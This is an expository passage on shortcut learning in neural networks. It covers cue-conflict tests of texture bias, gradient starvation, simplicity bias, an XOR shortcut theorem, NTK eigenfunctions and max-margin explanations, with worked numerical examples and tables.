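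Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both methods in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They point out that the shape bias does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many cue-conflict images are also hard to recognise. People's agreement about which texture they saw was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

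They also criticise the original test for considering only 16 categories, although the networks choose among a thousand classes. CNNs on average identified 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures in the cue-conflict images with this restriction, and 4% and 21% without it. Texture therefore accounts for 60% of the correct answers with the restriction and 84% without it, so the restriction does not explain the texture bias.

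Kim and colleagues built a new test from 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clocks, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberries, by texture. For each image, they recorded the rank $r$ of the correct class in the network's list of predictions, then averaged $1/r$ separately over the shape images and the texture images. Texture's share of the sum of the two averages was 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

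But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue in isolation, without setting shape against texture in the same image. A network can recognise both equally well and still follow texture whenever they conflict. The even score may also partly reflect the choice of classes, since the researchers selected ones that people and networks could recognise easily.

The strong claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture has not held up. The ImageNet-trained CNNs of 2018 mostly classified by texture when an unrelated texture covered the whole image, and later studies do not contradict this. It is less certain how much those networks needed texture in ordinary photographs, because no method has yet removed texture and shape to the same degree.

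### Measuring availability before training

Availability and predictivity together fit all the controlled experiments. Predictivity alone cannot explain why networks prefer one of two equally reliable cues, and simplicity alone cannot explain why they prefer a larger circle to a smaller square. The account becomes circular, however, if availability is inferred from which cue the network used. Part of the Waterbirds study has this problem. Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background predicted the label, found that networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, and concluded that the background must be more available than the bird.

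The experiments with amplified features and larger circles avoid this circularity because the researchers set the availability in advance. But size is not a general measure of availability. The single pixel that networks learned to use in marked photographs was available because it stood out in the same place every time.

Decoding features from an untrained network is another way to measure availability in advance, and Hermann and Lampinen found that it gave the right order for colour, shape and texture. It may not work for every kind of availability. In the amplification experiments, a linear classifier could recover both features perfectly from the input, however much larger one was, so decodability from the input would not have predicted which feature the network preferred. The parameter counts of Scimeca and colleagues can also be obtained before the main experiment, but this requires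 training many other networks.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calculates availability from the neural tangent kernel, using 500 training examples. The kernel is promising because it reflects both the architecture and the size of a feature, and researchers can compute it before training. The labels that networks learned had higher availability than the true labels. But those labels came from inspecting trained networks' predictions, so the result is an explanation after the fact. To test whether the measure can forecast what a network learns, researchers would have to rank candidate cues before training it. Even a successful forecast would cover only the cues they ranked, and they would be unlikely to include one like the padding strips that a network used to recognise aeroplanes.

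## How gradient descent favours the quicker feature

Gradient descent helps explain why networks tend to use the most available cue. It changes each parameter in proportion to how strongly that parameter affects the loss, so a feature with a stronger effect gains weight faster. Once that feature has lowered the loss, less error remains to drive the learning of other features.

### Two perfect features of different sizes

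A model with two weights is enough to show this. Every training example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a large feature $x_1 = 3y$ and a small feature $x_2 = y$. Both features predict the label perfectly by equally simple rules, so they differ only in size. The model's score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its margin (the score in favour of the correct label) is

$$m = 3w_1 + w_2$$

With two labels, the cross-entropy loss becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its slopes are

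$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = 3q, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds $3\eta q$ to $w_1$ and $\eta q$ to $w_2$. If both weights start from zero, $w_1$ is three times $w_2$ after every step, however $q$ changes. Substituting $w_1 = 3w_2$ gives $m = 9w_2 + w_2$, so the large feature supplies nine tenths of the margin. Its size counts twice, because it speeds up the growth of the weight and then multiplies that weight. For features of sizes $a_1$ and $a_2$, the contributions are in the ratio $a_1^2 : a_2^2$.

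When the margin reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the features contribute 4.5 and 0.5. If a shifted test reverses the large feature, the margin becomes $-4.5 + 0.5 = -4$, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 1.8%. If the test reverses the small feature instead, the margin is 4 and the model still predicts the correct label. More training makes the failure worse, because reversing the large feature always turns a margin of $m$ into $-0.8m$.

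Both weights share the same error term $q$. It falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where both weights grow about 75 times more slowly than they did at first. By then, the small feature has contributed only 0.5 to the margin. If it were the only feature, $q$ would still be 0.38 when its contribution reached 0.5, and its weight would be growing at three quarters of its original speed.

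We can calculate how much weight the small feature loses in this way. For very short steps, with $t$ the number of steps times $\eta$, the margin follows

$$m + e^m - 1 = (a_1^2 + a_2^2)\,t$$

With both features, the margin reaches 5 at $t \approx 15.2$, when $w_2 = 0.5$. In the same time, a model with only the small feature would reach a margin of 2.6, with $w_2 = 2.6$. The large feature therefore reduces the small feature's weight by about four fifths.

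Size has this effect because many pairs of weights fit the labels equally well. When both features make errors, one combination of weights has the lowest loss, and gradient descent approaches it whatever the sizes of the features, although it may take longer. This is probably why networks with linear units were relatively unbiased in the amplification experiments described earlier, where both features made errors.

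### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when learning one feature slows the learning of another. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed it for networks with many features in *Gradient Starvation* (2021). Their theory assumes a cross-entropy loss and uses the neural tangent kernel approximation described earlier, which treats a network's output as a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the two-weight model. The theory therefore leaves out how real networks form new features during training.

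Starvation requires the features to occur in the same examples. If half of the examples contain only the large feature and the other half only the small one, learning the large feature does not reduce the error on the second half. That error stays high until the model learns the small feature. Enough photographs of cows without pasture can keep the error high in the same way.

### Simplicity bias in ensembles and adversarial training

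A feature can also be quicker to learn because its rule is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They joined images of handwritten digits to photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half of the image was enough to predict the label, but the networks relied on the digit. Their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers randomised the digits, and barely changed when they randomised the photographs. A digit is a plain white shape on black and may also stand out more than a car, so the experiment does not separate simplicity from other kinds of availability.

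Shah and colleagues also found that two common remedies can fail. One is an ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately trained networks in the hope that they make different mistakes. But copies of the two-weight model that start from zero all give nine tenths of the margin to the large feature, and so does their average. Small differences in the starting weights would barely change that share.

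Adversarial training can make the imbalance worse. Suppose an adversary may change each feature by up to 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss most. The large feature then has an effective size of 2.5 and the small one 0.5, so $w_1$ grows five times as fast as $w_2$. On unaltered examples, the two features contribute to the margin in the ratio $3 \times 5 : 1$, so the large feature supplies 94% of it instead of 90%. This kind of training favours a large feature because small changes cannot erase it as easily, even if the feature is a shortcut.

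### Gradients that add up across examples

In the two-weight model, every example contains both features, but real features also differ in how many examples share them. Gradient descent averages the gradients of the individual examples, which add up where they agree and partly cancel or remain weak where they differ. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, argue that this explains why the same network can find general patterns in real data and memorise random data.

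They illustrate this with a linear model that has six inputs, four training examples and a fifth example for testing. Each of the first five inputs equals the label in one example and is zero in the others, so it identifies a single example. In the "real" dataset, the sixth input equals the label in every example. In the "random" dataset, it is always zero. With a squared-error loss, the average gradient on the real data moves the six weights in the proportions

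$$\left(\tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The weight of the shared input therefore grows four times as fast as the weight of any input that identifies one example. The model fits a training example when the shared weight and that example's own weight add up to 1, which happens at 0.8 and 0.2. On the test example, whose label is $-1$, the model's output is $-0.8$, which has the correct sign. On the random data, the weights of the four identifying inputs each grow to 1, and the output for the test example is 0. Those four weights would also have fitted the real data, but gradient descent gave the shared input most of the weight.

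Chatterjee and Zielinski connect this with how stable training is when one example is replaced. Removing an example hardly affects a gradient direction that many others share, but it eliminates a direction that only that example supports. Learning in the shared directions should therefore carry over to new data. They were concerned with memorisation, but the pattern that many examples share can also be a shortcut.

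The same calculation applies to the earlier collection of 100 photographs of cows and camels, 95 with the usual ground and 5 with the grounds swapped. One input is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and each photograph also has its own input, equal to its label. At the start, 95 photographs raise the weight on the ground input and 5 lower it, so it grows at an average rate of 0.90. The weight on each photograph's own input changes at a rate of only 0.01. The ground weight soon approaches 0.9, which leaves small errors on the 95 photographs and errors of about 1.9 on the 5 exceptions. The model then memorises the exceptions, about a hundred times more slowly than it learned the ground.

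This model has to memorise because it has no input for the animal. The table shows where training ends if we add an animal input that is always right but smaller than the ground input. The middle columns show each input's contribution to the output, and the last column shows the margin on a new photograph of a cow on sand.

| Size of animal input | Ground | Animal | Memorised, per exception | New cow on sand |
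|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such input | 0.89 | 0 | 1.89 | −0.89 (wrong) |
| One tenth | 0.74 | 0.17 | 1.58 | −0.58 (wrong) |
| One third | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 (right) |

All three models fit the 100 training photographs exactly. Errors on the exceptions can increase either the weight of the animal or the weights that memorise individual photographs. If the animal input is large enough, five exceptions are enough to make it dominate by the end of training, even though the model learned the ground first.

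Chatterjee and Zielinski propose reducing memorisation by replacing the average gradient with a more robust summary, such as the median for each weight. On their real dataset, the median changes only the weight for the shared input, because three of the four examples have a gradient of zero for each of the other four inputs. On the random dataset, every median is zero, so the model learns nothing.

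In the cow and camel example, the median would also discard the exceptions. If the animal input is one third the size of the ground input, the 95 ordinary photographs then determine both weights, and the ground again supplies nine tenths of the output. A new cow on sand has a margin of $-0.8$ instead of 0.41. A method that suppresses memorisation can therefore increase reliance on a shortcut, because it may discard the examples that contradict the shortcut.

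### An exclusive-or signal with a linear shortcut

The calculations so far used models that can only weigh fixed inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that must learn the intended feature during training. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label follows the exclusive-or rule (XOR): it is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same. The third number, the spurious feature, equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction $\lambda$, the minority group. The other numbers are random.

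The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch instead of the full training set. Every batch consists of new examples, so the network cannot lower its loss by memorising.

The third number gives consistent gradients. If $\lambda = 0.1$, nine examples in ten favour the same sign for its weight. The first number alone does not predict the label, since the examples in which it is $+1$ are split evenly between the two labels, and the same is true of the second. A hidden unit can detect XOR only by combining the two, and its initial weights contain very little of the right combination.

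Let $w_{sp}$ be the size of a unit's weight on the spurious feature and $w_{sig}$ the size of its weights in the direction useful for XOR. With $\theta$ for the initial size of the unit's weights, their early growth per step is roughly

$$\Delta w_{sp} \approx \eta\,(w_{sp} + \theta), \qquad \Delta w_{sig} \lesssim \eta\left(w_{sig} + \frac{\theta\,(\log d)^C}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Both grow in proportion to their current size, but the additional term is smaller for XOR by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, apart from the logarithm. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is 100. At this stage the spurious feature doesn't slow the learning of XOR. It simply has a large head start.

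LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. The table gives the number of steps in each phase as a function of $d$, up to constant factors.

| Phase | Length in steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d / d}\;/\;\eta$ | In each unit, the weight on the spurious feature takes the same sign as the unit's output weight |
| Ib | $\log\log d\;/\;\eta$ | Weights on the spurious feature grow exponentially until they determine almost every answer |
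| II | $\left(\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/\theta)\right)/\,\eta$ | Growth of those weights slows, and learning of XOR nearly stops |

Phase II takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins, so their error terms are small, as in the two-weight model. If $\gamma$ is the average size of the margins, the main term in the growth of $w_{sig}$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\gamma}$. The minority examples still have large errors that would favour XOR, but these examples are too rare to compensate.

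The theorem states that at the end of phase II, with a probability of at least $1 - d^{-C}$,

$$\text{majority accuracy} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \le d^{-C}$$

As $d$ grows, accuracy therefore tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. Margalit Glasgow had earlier proved that about the same number of steps is enough for such a network to learn XOR without the spurious feature, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning an intended feature that it could otherwise learn in that time.

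The proof requires the minority share $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, so the theorem does not cover a share that stays at, say, 5%. A share of $1/(\log d)^2$ would qualify, which is 4.7% for $d = 100$, 1.2% for $d = 10{,}000$ and 0.5% for $d = 1{,}000{,}000$. Only the analysis of phase II needs this condition, so the early lead of the spurious feature also holds for a constant share.

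### When the minority share stays constant

With a constant share of exceptions, the spurious feature stops growing when the network gives the correct label a probability of $1-\lambda$ on majority examples. The margin is then

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1 on the majority examples and 0.9 on the exceptions. Weighted by each group's share of the examples, these errors are $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.1 \times 0.9$. They cancel for the spurious feature because the two groups push it towards opposite signs. Both groups push the network towards XOR, so for XOR the errors add up to 0.18.

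LaBonte and Muthukumar use this balance to estimate when XOR would overtake the spurious feature in a simplified model of one hidden unit. If $s_0$ is the initial size of $w_{sig}$, the time, measured as the number of steps times $\eta$, is

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}$$

The table gives the result for $s_0 = 0.01$.

| Minority share | Margin at the balance | Time until XOR overtakes |
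|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

These figures show how strongly the delay depends on the minority share, but they are poor predictions of actual training times. The formula describes a single unit that starts at the balance point and leaves out the effect of XOR on the margins until the moment of overtaking. In a simulation with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a minority share of 10%, XOR remained suppressed throughout the run shown.

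In simulations with larger minority shares, several units began to learn XOR around step 500. The spurious feature grew and then shrank but never disappeared, and at high enough shares the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and have not proved the result for the full network. If the simplified model is a good guide, the theorem describes a delay in learning XOR rather than a permanent inability to learn it, and that delay grows without limit as the minority share shrinks.

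The phases matter for methods that use early mistakes to find the minority group. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly and then trains it again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the brief first run should last at least until phase I ends. Before then, the network does not rely fully on the spurious feature, and its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group.

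The analysis covers only networks with one hidden layer, inputs made of $+1$ and $-1$, and a single feature of each kind. Photographs contain many competing cues, which deep networks can combine over many layers.

### Large clusters and the kernel's eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, which measured availability in trained networks, also gives a theory of why shortcuts are quick to learn. In the neural tangent kernel approximation, the labels split into separate patterns called eigenfunctions, and the network learns each at its own speed. With a squared-error loss, the remaining error in pattern $i$ after time $t$ is

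$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \kappa_i t}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the eigenvalue of the pattern. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue loses its error ten times as fast.

To calculate the eigenvalues, the study assumes a linear network and data that form clusters, such as birds over water and birds over land. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another, a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data and its centre at a distance $\ell$ from zero has the eigenvalue

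$$\kappa = \sigma^2 + \pi\ell^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within the clusters. Large clusters have large eigenvalues. When most of the data carry a spurious feature, the patterns that correspond to it therefore come first.

The study also calculates the weight of each cluster's direction after training has converged:

$$w = \frac{\pi\ell}{\sigma^2 + \pi\ell^2}$$

The table applies both formulas to a cluster with 95% of the data and one with 5%, each with $\ell = 1$.

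| Variance within clusters | Speed of large cluster relative to small one | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 times | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 19 times | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the clusters are tight, the small feature is far slower to learn but catches up almost completely, whereas with more variance it never catches up. The weights in the upper row have the lowest possible squared error for a linear network, so longer training would not change them. In the XOR analysis, by contrast, a better solution exists, and the shortcut lasts because the network is slow to reach it.

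A further result concerns a remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed for gradient starvation. It adds a penalty on large outputs, which changes the loss to

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{c}{2}m^2$$

where $c$ sets its strength. In the two-weight model, the shared error term becomes $q - cm$. It is still the same for both weights apart from the factor of 3, so the large feature still supplies nine tenths of the margin. With $c = 0.1$, training stops at a margin of about 1.6, and reversing the large feature gives $-1.3$. The model is less confident but just as wrong.

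*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that in linear networks, as the margin penalty grows, the relative weights of the features approach those that a squared-error loss would give, which still favour the larger clusters. The penalty did move the boundary between the classes in a test with two-dimensional data, but limiting the margin does not by itself remove the preference for a shortcut.

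Experiments with nonlinear networks gave similar results. In a small convolutional network, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on a planted patch in images of digits and on the background in Waterbirds. When the researchers enlarged the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels, its availability, as measured by the kernel, rose. The formulas apply only to linear networks, and the formula for speed assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training.

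### Batch size and noise

SGD adds randomness to training because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient. Li and colleagues, who proposed one of the formal definitions of a shortcut, argue that this randomness favours the intended feature. They model training as an evolutionary game in which each example follows a "core" or "shortcut" strategy, depending on which part of the network its gradient mainly trains. An example's payoff is the fall in its own loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads to more examples. Examples also occasionally switch strategy at random, which represents mutation.

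The core strategy works better if most examples follow it, but the shortcut strategy is safer while few do. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how well the network has learned each part, training on the full dataset at every step ends with all examples following the shortcut strategy, while training on small random batches ends with all of them following the core strategy. Some small batches happen to contain many examples that follow the core strategy, so it does well in those batches even while it is rare overall.

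This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The model has separate core and shortcut parts from the start, so the theory does not explain how they form. As a check, the researchers examined one trained network and found that three of its 32 last-layer units represented the digit and one represented its colour. The proof also uses an effective number of examples instead of the actual number, so it describes real batches only approximately.

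One set of experiments used images of handwritten digits, labelled by which of two groups the digit belonged to, with colour matching the label in 90% of cases. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variance between images, compared with 16.6% for digit group, which fits the network's tendency to learn colour first. Test accuracy was 97.10% when each training step used the full dataset and 98.06% when it used a batch of 128 images.

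Li and colleagues take the difference as evidence that small batches reduce reliance on colour. But colour was as useful in this test as in training, and a difference of one point of accuracy could have many other causes. Training with small batches also makes hundreds of updates per pass through the data, compared with one for the full dataset. Li and colleagues also found that the shortcut bias fell as batches became smaller, which is better evidence because they measured the bias on images in which colour and digit conflict.

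Adding random noise to the pixels had the opposite effect to randomness in the updates. It increased reliance on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. The researchers attribute this to the noise obscuring features that account for little of the variance and giving the network something to memorise in place of the intended feature.

In all three analyses from 2025 and 2026, a shortcut gains an early lead because it produces stronger or more consistent gradients. In the XOR model, the later outcome depends on how many exceptions keep producing errors; in the kernel analysis, on the size and variance of the clusters; and in the game, on the randomness of the updates.

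The XOR theorem is compatible with the claim about small batches because it requires very large batches, whose updates contain little randomness. The simulations also used large batches, with 5,000 examples per step. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that analysing batches of a single example would need different techniques. Researchers could compare batch sizes directly by training the same network with each size for the same number of updates, then measuring its accuracy on the minority group.

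### Whether the data alone are to blame

The objection to the single-pixel experiments applies here too. If grass predicts "cow" in every training photograph, classifying by grass is a correct solution, and only the people who collected the photographs would be at fault.

The animal's shape fits such data as well as the grass does, so the data cannot show which rule people intended or explain why a network relies on the grass. In the two-weight model, the weights $(1.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(5/3, 0)$ all give a margin of 5 and therefore the same loss. Gradient descent from zero reaches only the first.

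How much a network relies on each feature can change even when the information in the data does not. If we divide the large feature by 3, it predicts the label exactly as before, but each feature now supplies half of the margin. Feature size is a property of the data, but its effect on the result depends on how gradient descent responds to it. Architecture also affects which rule a network learns. The two networks described at the beginning learned different rules from identical images of stars and moons.

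The XOR model is a stronger reply because the spurious feature is wrong in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, while XOR is right in all of them. A network that learned XOR would have a lower loss, and the same kind of network can learn it in the available time when the spurious feature is absent. In the earlier experiment, a network likewise relied on an easy feature that was right 80% of the time rather than a hard one that was right 90% of the time.

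This reply is somewhat weaker because the theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero, and the advantage of XOR over the shortcut in training loss shrinks with it. In the limit, the shortcut is almost a correct solution. When the minority share stays constant, the shortcut is clearly not close to correct, and the simulations suggest that the network can eventually learn XOR.

Changing the data can help even if the training method is to blame. A common remedy is to discard some majority examples, which raises the minority share. In the XOR model, this slows the early growth of the spurious feature. In the one-unit calculation, raising the share from 1% to 10% also shortens the time before XOR takes over, from 59 to 13. The minority examples do not have to become as common as the majority for either effect to occur, but someone has to know which examples are in the minority.

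## Why the shortcut survives when training error reaches zero

A network can correctly label all 100 photographs in the earlier collection of cows and camels, including the 5 with the grounds swapped, without learning to recognise the animals. As the linear models in the previous section showed, it can classify 95 photographs by the ground, memorise the other 5, and still mislabel a new photograph of a cow on a beach.

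It is less obvious why training leads to this solution when one based on the animal would fit the same photographs. The proposed explanations differ mainly in their assumptions about how reliable the intended feature is.

### Model size and minority groups

A model with less room to memorise should find it harder to keep a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is whether the hair is blond and the misleading cue is gender. For CelebA they trained ResNet-10 networks of widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network. They weighted the loss so that every group counted equally, however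 few examples it had.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, networks with zero training error | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models with zero training error | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy improved with model size, so the large models would have looked better on an ordinary test. But they did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds over land, even though they had classified every training example in those groups correctly.

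Using a smaller model helped only when the loss gave more weight to the exceptions to the shortcut. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without this weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Without the weighting, a small model that cannot fit every training example will misclassify the few exceptions. A large model can fit them too, by memorising them.

Experiments on 3,000 artificial examples confirmed that the shortcut was responsible. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the majority and minority groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse.

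### The cost of memorising

Cross-entropy training does not stop at zero training error, because larger margins still lower the loss. For a linear classifier that can fit its training set, gradient descent slowly approaches a particular solution, the max-margin classifier. Up to scale, it is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

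$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

We can compare solutions by their sum of squared weights, where smaller is better. Suppose each of the 100 photographs has a ground input of $+1$ or $-1$, an animal input of $+1$ or $-1$, and an input of its own that equals its label and is zero in every other photograph. The animal input has the wrong sign in 10 photographs, perhaps because the animal is blurred.

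A weight of 1 on the ground gives the ordinary photographs a margin of 1 and the 5 exceptions a margin of $-1$. Each exception then needs a weight of 2 on its own input, so the sum of the squared weights is $1 + 5\times 2^2 = 21$. A weight of 1 on the animal leaves 10 photographs to correct in the same way, which gives a sum of $1 + 10\times 2^2 = 41$. The table also gives the sums for a balanced set of 10 photographs, which keeps the 5 exceptions and only 5 of the others, with one misleading animal among them.

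| Solution | All 100 photographs | Balanced set of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise everything | 100 | 10 |
| Use the ground, memorise its exceptions | 21 | 21 |
| Use the animal, memorise its errors | 41 | 5 |

A classifier that uses both the ground and the animal lowers the objective further. If errors in the animal cue are spread evenly over the groups, the minimum for the full set is about 15, with roughly twice as much weight on the ground as on the animal. This classifier still mislabels a clearly visible cow on sand.

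Sagawa and colleagues prove a general version of the comparison. The weight norm needed to fit the training data grows with the number of exceptions if the model relies on the spurious feature, but with the size of the whole training set if it relies on a noisier intended feature. As a result, the worst group's accuracy is at most one third in large enough linear models. The theorem applies only when exceptions make up at most one in 2,001 examples, far fewer than in either image dataset, so the evidence for realistic proportions comes from the experiments.

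The comparison also explains why giving the exceptions extra weight fails in large models. The weights multiply the losses but do not change the requirement that every margin be at least 1, so training approaches the same classifier with or without them. Discarding majority examples does change the requirement. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best small network trained on all the data. Their average accuracies were almost equal (88.9% and 88.7%).

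### Two failures with a perfect intended feature

In that account, the network relies less on the animal because it is the noisier cue. But in many tasks the intended feature determines the label, as a bird's body does in Waterbirds. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks where the intended feature is always right and simple to use, while the spurious one is sometimes wrong. They found that these classifiers can still fail in two ways, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

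Geometric skew arises because some examples are harder than others. Suppose the animal input always has the right sign but varies in strength, since some animals are far away. The faintest of the 95 ordinary photographs has a strength of 0.2. The faintest of the 5 exceptions has a strength of 1, because so small a sample is unlikely to include a very faint animal. With weights $a$ on the animal and $g$ on the ground, the hardest examples require

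$$0.2a + g \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad a - g \ge 1$$

Using the animal alone requires $a = 5$, which makes $a^2 + g^2 = 25$. The solution with the smallest $a^2 + g^2$, about 3.2, is $a = 5/3$ and $g = 2/3$. It classifies all 100 photographs correctly without memorising any, but it mislabels every new exception whose animal has a strength below 0.4.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed that, on real images, the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Fitting the few exceptions with the intended feature therefore requires a much smaller norm than fitting every example with it. If $r$ is the ratio of the smaller norm to the larger and the ground input is $+1$ or $-1$, the weight on the spurious feature lies between $1 - 2\sqrt r$ and $1/r - 1$. In the example,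 $r = 1/5$, and the weight of 0.67 falls within those limits.

Statistical skew depends only on how often each kind of example occurs. Let the animal input always equal the label, so that all animals are equally clear. The max-margin classifier then ignores the ground completely, but gradient descent takes extremely long to reach it. With a loss of $e^{-m}$ for a margin $m$, and $t$ for the number of very short steps times their length, the margins on ordinary photographs and exceptions are

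$$m_{\text{ord}} = \log(1+2pt), \qquad m_{\text{exc}} = \log(1+2(1-p)t)$$

where $p$ is the share of ordinary photographs. The weight on the animal is half the sum of the two margins, and the weight on the ground is half their difference. For $p = 0.95$:

| $t$ | Weight on animal | Weight on ground | Ground relative to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
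| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The classifier learns its weight on the ground early, and that weight never shrinks. The ground's relative influence falls only because the weight on the animal keeps growing logarithmically. In this example, the classifier still labels a new cow on ordinary sand correctly. At $t = 100$ it fails only if the sand is about 2.7 times as vivid as in training, so statistical skew alone can be a fairly mild fault.

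To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which every image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a conflicting one. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

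Linear classifiers on tasks this easy do not rely on the spurious feature if both skews are absent. The researchers expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too, and they doubt that a single remedy will fix all of these failures.

### The preference for large margins

A small change to the last example makes the failure much worse. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept an intended feature that always equals the label and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, but made the shortcut ten times as large and added 298 inputs of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. The classifier was right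 on about 30% of new examples that contradicted the shortcut.

The noise inputs make memorising cheap. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with 10 exceptions, 500 noise inputs, a ground input of size 10 and an animal input of size 1. Using the animal alone takes a weight of 1, so the cost is 1. Alternatively, a weight of 0.3 on the ground contributes 3 to the margin of an ordinary photograph and $-3$ to that of an exception, which then needs about 4 from its own noise. The 500 noise values have a squared length of about 500, so a small weight on each of them is enough, and the cost per exception is $4^2/500 = 0.032$. The total is

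$$0.3^2 + 10\times 0.032 = 0.41$$

Memorising one photograph slightly changes the scores of the others, because their noise overlaps by chance. The ground contributes 3 to the score where 1 would be enough, which leaves a margin for these changes. The shortcut solution therefore needs less than half as much weight as a solution based on the animal, even though the animal always indicates the correct label.

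Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature when there are few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, and the shortcut is large enough. The classifier then labels new exceptions correctly at most half the time. This result is stronger than showing that the classifier gives the shortcut some weight, since such a classifier can still label every test example correctly.

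A shortcut can survive at zero training error even when the model has no more parameters than examples, which complicates the explanation based on model size. A classifier with 300 weights cannot memorise 1,000 arbitrary labels, but it may memorise the labels of the minority of examples that contradict a shortcut. Showing that a model is too small to fit random labels therefore does not rule out memorised exceptions.

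### Limiting the margin

If the shortcut survives because training favours large margins, a loss that favours equal margins should help. Relying on the background tends to make margins unequal, because it raises the margins of ordinary photographs and lowers those of exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that, on their artificial data, a linear classifier with fewer weights than training examples can give every example the same margin only by using the intended feature alone.

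They propose four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, and call the approach margin control. One of them replaces the margin $m$ in the logistic loss with a damped version:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-d}\right), \qquad d = \frac{m}{1+e^{m/T}}$$

The quantity $d$ peaks when the margin $m$ is about $1.28\,T$, where the constant $T$ sets the target, so the loss is lowest there and increases for larger margins. Another version reflects the loss at a chosen threshold. The remaining two add a penalty proportional to $\log(1+m^2)$ or to $m^2$. Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed the $m^2$ penalty to counter gradient starvation.

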